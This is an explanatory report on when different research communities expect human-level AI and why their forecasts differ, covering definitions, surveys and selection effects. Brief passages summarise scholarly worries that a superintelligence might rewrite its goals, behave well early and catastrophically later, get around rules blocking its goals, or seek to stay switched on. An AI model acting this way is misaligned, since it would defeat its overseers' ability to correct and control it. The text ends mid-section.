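# When different research communities expect human-level AI, and why they disagree

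## What is being forecast, and by whom?

Human-level artificial intelligence means, loosely, AI that can do most or all of the work that people do. People in the field call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. Governments, funders and researchers use timelines to judge how soon they need to be ready, and the published ones run from the next year or two to well into the next century. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some arises because forecasters use similar names for different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, gives the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating a capability and the economist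 is dating its effect on the economy. But the review adds that even people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different dates.

### Events with similar names

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors at leading AI conferences, uses two much-quoted definitions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The first definition is of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes plumbing and surgery as well as accounting. Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could arrive before anyone used such machines. They also had to assume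 that science continues without major disruption, so a respondent who expected a world war could not factor it into the forecast.

Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined by occupations rather than tasks. It arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Before estimating when this would happen, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and thought of a job likely to be among the last to go. Because a job consists of tasks, Grace and colleagues reason that a world with HLMI ought to have FAOL already or be close to it. Yet respondents have given very different dates for the two, which is one of several signs that a survey's wording affects its answers.

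These definitions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question was only about what people could build. In one chapter they also use "HLMI" for an older and much lower bar from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which a machine has to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Readers who see a date for "HLMI" have to check which definition it refers to.

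The term AGI is even looser. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts, successful forecasters and the public. Its definition covers only non-physical work and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

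The organizers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) used a different definition. Their *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people. This includes physical jobs, but the AI doesn't have to be adopted. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone, because they expected robots to delay the last part of the 90%.

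A system that outperforms nearly all lawyers and programmers but costs three times their wages could therefore count as AGI for the LEAP panel and still fail the summit's test. A system that could do every job cheaply, but that its developer kept in-house, would pass the summit's test but not count as AGI for the panel.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than all of these. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the term for AI "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The group also forecasts earlier milestones. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when there will be a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working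 without AI. This milestone covers only one occupation, so a date for it is not a date for HLMI, though a forecaster who expects automated research to speed up everything else may put the two close together.

| Event | Share of human work | Physical work? | Standard and cost | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
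| FAOL (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
| AGI, LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost | Commercial availability, and most panelists agree that AGI exists |
| AGI, summit (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*) | More than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | Yes | Better and cheaper than human workers | Feasibility |
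| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | Much better than the best humans; no cost limit | Existence |

Other definitions do not refer to jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) measures AI systems against the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this standard into ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception, and scores systems on each. A weak long-term memory therefore directly lowers a system's score, whereas under the job-based definitions it matters only if it stops the system from doing the work.

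The difference between feasibility and adoption matters more if the technology spreads slowly. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades, but also that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch.

Even a fixed definition can leave the year of arrival unclear. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan for walking into it, but cannot say afterwards which step took them inside. Ord thinks it is already getting misty, and mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that current AI should count as AGI. He would rather date the point where AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or has doubled the pace of technological progress, because most plans need to have their effect before then. A reader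 objected that nobody knows how to measure such a threshold and that people would argue for years over whether AI had crossed it. Ord replied that crisp definitions make people focus on the wrong thing. For example, forecasters who must date the automation of 99% of remote jobs get stuck on the last 1%, which may stay with humans for reasons of legal responsibility, however powerful AI becomes.

LEAP counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. The panelists first give the probability that this will happen before 2100, and then the year they expect it, supposing that it happens. The second answer has to be read together with the first. If someone gives a 60% chance of AGI before 2100 and a median year of 2050 if it does arrive, their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is half of 60%, or 30%.

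### Reading a forecast

A timeline is best understood as a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each year. Forecasters usually report a few points on it. The 50% year is the median date, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event will happen between the 10% and 90% years.

The median date and the most likely year (the mode) often differ, because there is a limit to how soon the event can happen but almost none to how late. Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version Ord read in early 2026, which Kokotajlo has since revised, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to summarizing this forecast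 as "four years" because almost everyone would hear "between three and five years".

Newspapers have made this mistake. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and others had compared its old most likely year with the output of a new model run with median settings. With a lopsided probability distribution, comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast appear to move later when the forecaster has not changed it.

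A median date also hides how much probability lies close by. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who date HLMI in December 2026:

| | Chance by the end of 2029 | 10% year | Median date | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3% | 2033 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Ben | 30% | 2028 | 2040 | After 2100 |

Ana thinks HLMI needs another decade or so of steady work. Ben thinks present methods may be nearly enough, and that if they are not, nobody knows what is missing. Their median dates are the same, but Ben's probability of HLMI within three years is ten times Ana's. A table of medians would hide this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for HLMI that soon.

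One person's uncertainty is also different from disagreement between people. Suppose everyone on one panel is uncertain and gives Ben's curve. On another panel, each member is certain of a single year, and those years are spread out in the same way as Ben's probabilities. The average curve is the same for both panels, even though nearly everyone on the second is certain of the wrong year.

Published averages can obscure how much respondents disagree. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and then averaged the curves. Their chart has a narrower confidence band for 2023 than for 2022, but they warn that this is because the larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, not because respondents agreed more.

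Specialists also confuse one person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. In the discussion under the summit survey, one commenter argued that its answers understated the uncertainty, and pointed to Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence, 2027 to 2195. Another replied that this range describes one person's beliefs, while the survey's spread describes many people's medians. Forecasts with very different medians can also overlap a good deal, as Ord shows by plotting three forecasters' 2023 curves for the automation of remote work together.

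### Who makes the forecasts

Machine ethics is research on building machines that can act on ethical principles or reason about them. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025) describes how researchers write moral rules into a system, let it learn from its surroundings, or combine the two. AI ethics is the wider study of AI's moral and social effects, and it deals mostly with present harms such as social bias.

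Here, "the AI safety community" means researchers who work on AI mainly because it might cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of their technical work is called alignment, or making AI behave as people intend.

Machine learning researchers build and study AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, this group consisted of people who had recently published in one of six leading venues. Grace and colleagues value the respondents' familiarity with the technology but caution that these researchers are experts in AI research, not forecasting.

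Some forecasters are superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in tournaments that are mostly about geopolitics. Others contribute to platforms such as Metaculus, which pools hundreds of predictions, or build models of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025) includes computer scientists, economists and technologists among its experts.

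Staff of AI companies see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have reason to talk up their work and raise money on it. In its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours weighs this conflict of interest against their early access.

These labels are rough, and some people fit more than one. Eli Lifland is a leader of Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters, and co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI. A company engineer who publishes at a big conference is also a machine learning researcher, and some projects claim to be both machine ethics and alignment. Safety and ethics are more clearly separated. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields.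 Opinions also differ within the safety community. One commenter on the summit survey guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

People's forecasts can also affect which community they join. Another commenter observed that people who think AGI is very far off have less reason to go into AI safety, and that those who worry about present-day AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. Differences between these groups' forecasts therefore partly reflect this self-selection.

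### Three ways to reach a date

The simplest method is to ask people, through surveys, pooled predictions or betting markets. Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend, such as the length of tasks that AI can complete, until it reaches a point they equate with human-level AI. Or they can model what drives progress, such as computing power and research labor, and include AI's contribution to its own development.

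Lifland and colleagues use two methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They extend recent progress in a straight line, and they separately run a model in which automation speeds up later progress. Both methods require judgment, since someone has to decide what point on the trend counts as a superhuman researcher. The AI Futures Project therefore separates its models' outputs from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which the forecasters adjust those outputs for what they think the models leave out.

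## When do machine ethics and AI ethics researchers expect human-level AI?

Nobody appears to have asked machine ethicists, as a group, when they expect human-level AI. AI Impacts knows of 20 surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, and describes the participants as mostly experts in AI or related areas, with a large contingent of others. The Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* reports a canvass of experts about AI ethics in 2030. A majority worried that AI development would still be mainly about profit and social control, but this doesn't show when they expect human-level AI, or whether they expect it at all.

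There is no median date for machine ethicists, so any median quoted for them is a guess. Some indirect evidence comes from a 2012–13 survey that included people interested in the philosophy and theory of AI, and from the field's own books and papers, which show what kind of machine its researchers had in mind.

### The nearest survey

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers to a questionnaire they sent to 549 people. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" in their own sense, which is easier to meet because a machine need only match a typical person in most professions. One expert replied that they didn't know what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because existing ones, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", might have linked the questionnaire to a particular camp.

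Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could choose any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

The first of the four groups had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organized. They were mostly theory-minded and non-technical, and often critical of big claims about easy progress. The second group attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, and believed AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The third came from the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth consisted of the 100 most cited living authors in AI. The table gives each group's median answers.

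| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

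Attendees of the AGI conferences heavily influenced the overall 50% date of 2040. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and the other three groups all had medians of 2048 or 2050. As Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), people who specialize in AGI might be expected to favor early dates, and they were also the most likely to respond.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of these figures. Only 7 people ticked "never" for the 50% point, but 28, about one in six, did so for the 90% point. Including them would make the median 90% dates later. In a question about promising research approaches, nearly 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4% said "never" to a 50% chance. Some people must have either skipped the date or given one for an event they thought no method would help bring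 about.

The Thessaloniki group's median of 2048 is the closest thing to a figure for machine ethicists, but it is a weak proxy because the questionnaire did not ask whether respondents worked on ethics. Machine ethics did come up at the conference, whose volume includes an attack on it by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013). The questionnaire did ask for home disciplines, and only 20 of the 170 respondents across all four groups named philosophy. Even if all 20 were at Thessaloniki, they would make up less than half of that group's 43 replies. But many machine ethicists are computer scientists, so the number of philosophers doesn't show how many machine ethicists replied.

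The conference's skeptics may also be missing from the figures. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether other non-respondents shared his view, Müller and Bostrom emailed 11 from the conference and 17 from the group of most cited authors, urging them to respond. One conference participant replied, with a 50% date decades later than that group's median, and two of the most cited authors replied, with dates earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that most non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies were too few to test it.

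Those in the group who answered evidently took the possibility of advanced AI seriously, even though they were critical of the idea that progress would be easy. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence arriving, compared with 90% among the AGI attendees and 50% among the most cited authors. On average, they gave an 18% chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, more than twice the most cited authors' 8%.

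### What machine ethicists set out to build

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted moral machines into four kinds. In the weakest sense, a machine is an ethical agent if its actions have ethical consequences, as a digital watch's do when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has features that people usually attribute to one another, such as consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts about something). Scholars still argue about these categories. Czyszczoń (2025), for instance,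 reassesses them in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Watches and cash machines don't need human-level AI, and neither do explicit agents that work in a limited area. Moor gave the example of a system that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. It could keep track of supplies and decide whom to help first, perhaps more fairly than the officials did. He thought lack of common sense was the most serious objection to ethical robots, but that a robot with little of it might still do a job like this well enough.

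An explicit agent that could cope with any situation a person might meet would come close to human-level AI. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), an earlier version of the essay, Moor wrote that the likelihood of competent ethical decision makers "over a wide range of situations" in the near future was "undoubtedly small".

Moor put full ethical agents even further away. He thought robots were not likely to become persons "in the foreseeable future, if at all". This doesn't imply a late date for human-level AI, because Moor defines full agents by consciousness and free will, and the usual definitions of HLMI and AGI require neither. A machine might do every job better and more cheaply than people without being conscious, so Moor could consistently have expected HLMI in 2040 and full ethical agents never. He advised aiming for explicit agents, partly because they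 were "not so sophisticated that they might never exist".

Many AI researchers of the time did think human-level AI was remote, so machine ethicists who ignored it were in line with the people building AI. In 2006 Moor helped to organize AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College where participants voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The organizers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and only nine expected it within 25 years. Few voters were ethicists, and "every other aspect" is a stricter test than doing people's jobs.

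Language models now do part of what Moor thought unlikely, at least in form. They give ethical judgments, with reasons, on almost any situation a user describes. Moor would have tested them on the reasons, because people disagree too much about the right answers. Whether today's systems would pass is disputed. Vishwanath and Slavkovik think the systems still fall short at deliberating about dilemmas, improving on past decisions and taking account of every morally important case.

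Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009), one of the field's founding books, depends even less on human-level AI. As Vishwanath and Slavkovik explain, it places machines on a scale from operational morality, for systems with little autonomy and little sensitivity to moral matters, to full moral agency, which humans have. In between is functional morality, which a machine has if it is moderately autonomous, can notice when something morally important is at stake, and makes acceptable choices. Vishwanath and Slavkovik argue that self-driving cars already meet this definition. If so, cars that meet the field's target have been on the road for years, and nobody working towards it had to estimate when AI would match people in general. Wallach and Allen did make one near-term prediction, that a computer system acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophic incident within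 a few years.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, also helped found the field. They built systems that weigh a few duties in narrow medical settings. One of their robots reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot weighs respect for that choice against the harm of a missed dose to decide when to tell a doctor. This requires a precise account of a few duties, which the Andersons could supply with the technology they had.

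Ethicists disagree about moral machines more than these projects suggest. For *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* (2021), Andreia Martinho and colleagues had AI ethics scholars sort statements by how far they agreed with them, and looked for people who sorted them alike. Five outlooks emerged:

- machine ethics is the way forward;
- it is safe and sufficient to verify that a system behaves ethically;
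- machines should be uncertain about morality, and need human values if they are to avoid a moral dystopia;
- machines cannot be moral reasoners at all;
- machines could be better moral agents than people.

None of these outlooks implies a date for human-level AI. Someone who denies that machines can reason morally might still expect them to replace accountants and surgeons by 2035, since on that view a machine could do the work without moral reasoning.

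### Machine ethics for superintelligence

A minority did write about machines at or above the human level. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that machine ethicists typically had in mind machines more capable than those of the day but less capable than people. They thought this focus reasonable for the near future, but argued that it let researchers rely on assumptions that would fail for a superintelligence. An ordinary robot cannot redesign itself. People are more powerful than it is, so they can give it reasons to cooperate. Engineers can test it in conditions much like those it will work in, and improve it step by step under supervision. A superintelligence might rewrite its own goals, have no need to bargain, and behave well at one stage of its development but catastrophically at a later one. If progress were sudden enough, it would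 also be free to act on whatever goals it had.

Shulman and colleagues argue that work should start early because nobody knows when such machines will need guidance, and finding out how to provide it may take extensive research. They add that the consequences would be so large that even a low probability of superintelligence justifies preparing for it, so their case does not depend on an early date.

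Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, are only slightly more specific. They cite many researchers who have argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce an uncontrollable machine "sometime in the next century". They quote Moor, who co-edited the volume containing their chapter, as saying that more powerful machines need more powerful machine ethics. To show how hard that is, they imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and then enforce, exactly and forever, whatever moral theory people give it. The genie might maximize pleasure by filling the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience, or minimize suffering by painlessly killing everyone. They argue that a superintelligence would get around rules that blocked its goals, and that it might learn the wrong lesson if it were taught ethics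 through examples.

The Andersons had insisted that there can be "no vagueness in the programming of a machine". Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that anyone can yet describe human values that exactly, and suggest working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. They point out that philosophers have failed to agree on a moral theory in more than two thousand years, so the fifty more years in the story might not be enough. They do not mean the fifty years as a forecast.

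Yampolskiy agreed about the danger but thought machine ethics was the wrong response. He argued that no ethical code would satisfy everyone, because people's norms differ, and that a machine that behaved as well as a human would still sometimes behave badly. In an interview with Muehlhauser, he described the goal of machine ethics as an "artificial ethicist". He wanted engineers to build machines that are "inherently safe and law abiding" instead. They might confine a powerful system, ask it only questions that people could eventually answer without its help, and require every generation of a self-improving system to prove that it is safe. He also argued that AGI research is unethical and that review boards should be able to restrict it. His argument is that if a machine can design its successor as well as a human engineer could, its safety mechanisms have to survive thousands of redesigns.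 He doesn't say when he expects such a machine.

The machine ethics researchers who worried most about superintelligence didn't commit to a year either. They thought the problem was hard and that nobody could be sure how much time there was, which was enough for their purposes.

### Ethicists who reject the question

AI ethicists who study systems already in use have little need to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Writers often call their subjects "near-term" issues and contrast them with "long-term" ones such as an AI takeover. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with AI safety, argues for dropping both labels because they assume a timeline. He writes that until about 2021 people tended to expect the critical breakthrough to be decades away, but that by 2024 many leading experts thought it might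 come before 2030, which makes the label "long-term" confusing.

Some AI ethicists object to the idea of AGI itself. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that AGI is too undefined for engineers to test its safety properly, whereas they can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific purpose. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks instead. They also argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, an objection that applies regardless of when AGI might arrive.

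Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating "AGI" as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that people who use the term "AGI" seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and that the term encourages bad science and makes value judgments look like technical ones. They want the field to pursue several specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

Researchers outside ethics also have doubts about the term. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe? (2022)* surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Only 58% agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field, and only 57% agreed that recent research had made significant progress towards it. The survey's organizers warned that the answers might depend on how respondents defined AGI and whether they thought it was well defined.

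The best reply to these critics is that forecasters don't have to use the word "intelligence". "When could machines do a surgeon's work better and more cheaply than surgeons?" is a sensible question even if "general intelligence" is a confused concept, and HLMI and FAOL each combine many such questions. Muehlhauser and Helm avoided the word for a similar reason and wrote about how well a machine achieves its goals across a wide variety of environments. Häggström bases the case for existential risk on a machine that far surpasses people in whatever abilities matter for taking over the world, and calls it reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that such a machine is decades away. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody could test an all-purpose system for safety, knowing how soon companies might have one becomes more important.

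Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still have a point. Somebody has to choose which tasks count and how well a machine must do them, and people with different aims will choose differently. This seriously weakens a headline such as "AGI by 2030", but is much less of a problem for a forecast that states its definition.

An ethicist might therefore decline to give a date for any of several reasons. One might think that human-level AI is at least a century away, perhaps because she doubts that present methods will get there. Another might study bias in hiring software and not need a date, because employers are already using the software. A third might think that "human-level AI" is too confused an idea to have a date.

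Suppose that a company builds a system next year that can do every office job better and more cheaply than people. Carla would have been badly wrong. Dev's work would still be worth doing, and he would probably have more of it. Esther could admit that the system was remarkable but still deny that it had a single property called general intelligence.

Only Carla has made a forecast, and real people are harder to classify. Dreyfus refused to answer the questionnaire partly because he thought its framing was biased, but he also thought that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failures of AI research, so he at least didn't expect it soon. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker has called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted in Häggström), but someone could agree with her about the danger and still expect machines to do most jobs by 2035. Most of the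 machine ethics literature is closer to Dev's position than to Carla's, and counting it as a forecast of late dates would make the field look more skeptical than the evidence supports.

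## When do AI safety researchers concerned with existential risk expect it?

AI safety researchers often publish dates for human-level AI and revise them in public, whereas machine ethicists have published hardly any. The clearest figures for safety researchers as a group come from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026, before the meeting, attendees gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could automate more than 90% of 2025 roles. Fifty-nine let the organizers publish their answers, and 48 also answered an optional question about the year by which they saw a 25% chance.

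| | 50% chance of AGI by | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean answer | 2034 | 2030 |
| Middle half of answers | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |

The group's median estimates were a 25% chance of AGI within about four years and a 50% chance within seven. Of the respondents, 22% gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 73% gave at least that chance by 2035.

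None of the safety leaders gave a 50% date later than 2045. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, about a quarter of answers were earlier than 2045, by one reader's estimate from the published chart. Those researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and they answered more than two years earlier, so the two sets of dates aren't directly comparable. Even so, the safety leaders agreed with one another far more than the machine learning researchers did.

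Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work. One pointed out that more than 10% of roles, such as those of construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers, are manual or need something like a human body. If so, AI that could do every desk job would still fall short of the 90% threshold, and AGI in this sense would have to wait for capable robots. The survey didn't ask about computer jobs separately, but one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for them. If everyone had done the same, the median for those jobs would be between 2030 and 2032. Another respondent noted that many arguments for slow change are about how long it takes to adopt a technology. Those arguments don't justify a later date here, because the question is about feasibility.

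Respondents also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Those who expected AGI later tended to see less risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation may be weak partly because 2100 is so far away. Even the person who expected AGI in 2045 left 55 years for something to go wrong, so an early date adds to the risk mainly by leaving less time to prepare. How much that matters depends on how hard someone thinks it is to make AI safe.

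### Who joins the field, and who gets invited

The critic who guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking on AI safety also complained that the organizers invited people partly because they shared an outlook, had them read memos by some of that outlook's most central figures, polled them, and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. One organizer agreed that the guest list leaned this way, but thought that was fair for an event about existential risk. The organizer doubted that the memos had changed many answers, because attendees' votes soon decided which memos got attention and many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them.

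The complaint was about memos on who might use AI to seize power, so the memos matter less for the dates than for the questions about priorities. The guest list does matter for the dates. Another commenter listed five groups with different outlooks on existential risk, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people around the company Anthropic. One attendee thought about two and a half of the five had decent representation at the summit.

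People who expect AGI late are less likely to go into AI safety, and surveying a wider range of safety researchers wouldn't remove this selection effect. If a hundred researchers had all read the same evidence and their predicted dates for AGI were evenly spread between 2030 and 2090, their median would be 2060. If only those with dates before 2050 went into AI safety, a survey of safety researchers would find a median of 2040.

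AI Impacts tried to measure this effect among an earlier generation of forecasters. Its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, last updated in 2020, uses public statements collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. AI Impacts converted each statement into the first year by which its author seemed to think human-level AI would more likely than not exist. For statements made since 2000, the median was 2033 among people working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, 2031 among futurists and 2101 among everyone else.

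AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* proposes that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to go into AGI. AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on this bias, because wishful thinking and other errors would probably widen the gaps too. The bias would then be at most about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades more between AI researchers and outsiders. But AI Impacts couldn't rule out that the AGI researchers simply knew more.

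These figures rest on 41 statements made over at least twelve years, with only six each from the futurists and the outsiders. None of the groups consists of safety researchers, and people who fear AGI might differ from those who hope to build it. So I would be wrong to subtract twenty years of bias from the summit's median.

A selection effect can explain why safety researchers give earlier dates than other people, but it doesn't show which group is right.

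### Familiarity with the arguments

People in AI safety have also encountered arguments that outsiders haven't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety concepts and their views on risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

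The survey did not ask when respondents expected AGI. Its chart headed "Desired AGI Timelines" shows when they thought AGI should be built. The closest evidence on expected dates comes from statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
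| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers stand out on all three statements, but there were very few of them. All nine averages that Field reports for this group are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave these ratings. Most of the survey's safety researchers came from one fellowship program in Cambridge. The first statement also combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could strongly disagree with it.

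The respondents least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the basic concepts.

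That advice makes most sense if people are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. But they may also not know the arguments because they are unconcerned, since people who think AGI is remote have little reason to learn the vocabulary of a field devoted to it. Safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning concepts. A survey taken at one time can't show whether learning the other group's subject would change anyone's mind.

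### Greenblatt's changes of mind

Following one forecaster over time avoids some of these problems, because the person stays the same while the evidence changes. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has given probabilities for the full automation of AI research and development several times since the start of 2025. By full automation he means that an AI company could fire all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%.

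| Time of forecast | Chance by the start of 2029 | Further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 50% by the start of 2033 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 45% by the start of 2033 |
| April 2026 | About 26% | 50% by early 2031, for a slightly easier milestone |

Greenblatt explained the first change in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025). He had thought that 2025 might bring unusually fast progress as companies greatly expanded training by trial and error. One sign would have been an eight-hour time horizon on tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems, meaning that AI succeeded half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. The time horizon did grow faster in 2025, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 days in 2024, but there was no very large jump.

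He arrived at his lower probability for 2029 by working through the remaining steps. AI would probably first have to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He gave this about a 25% chance, since the length of tasks AI can complete would have to double every 96 days. He then expected around two more years before AI could do all research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half before it could do the rest of AI research. For all of this to happen before 2029, several steps would have to go faster than he expected.

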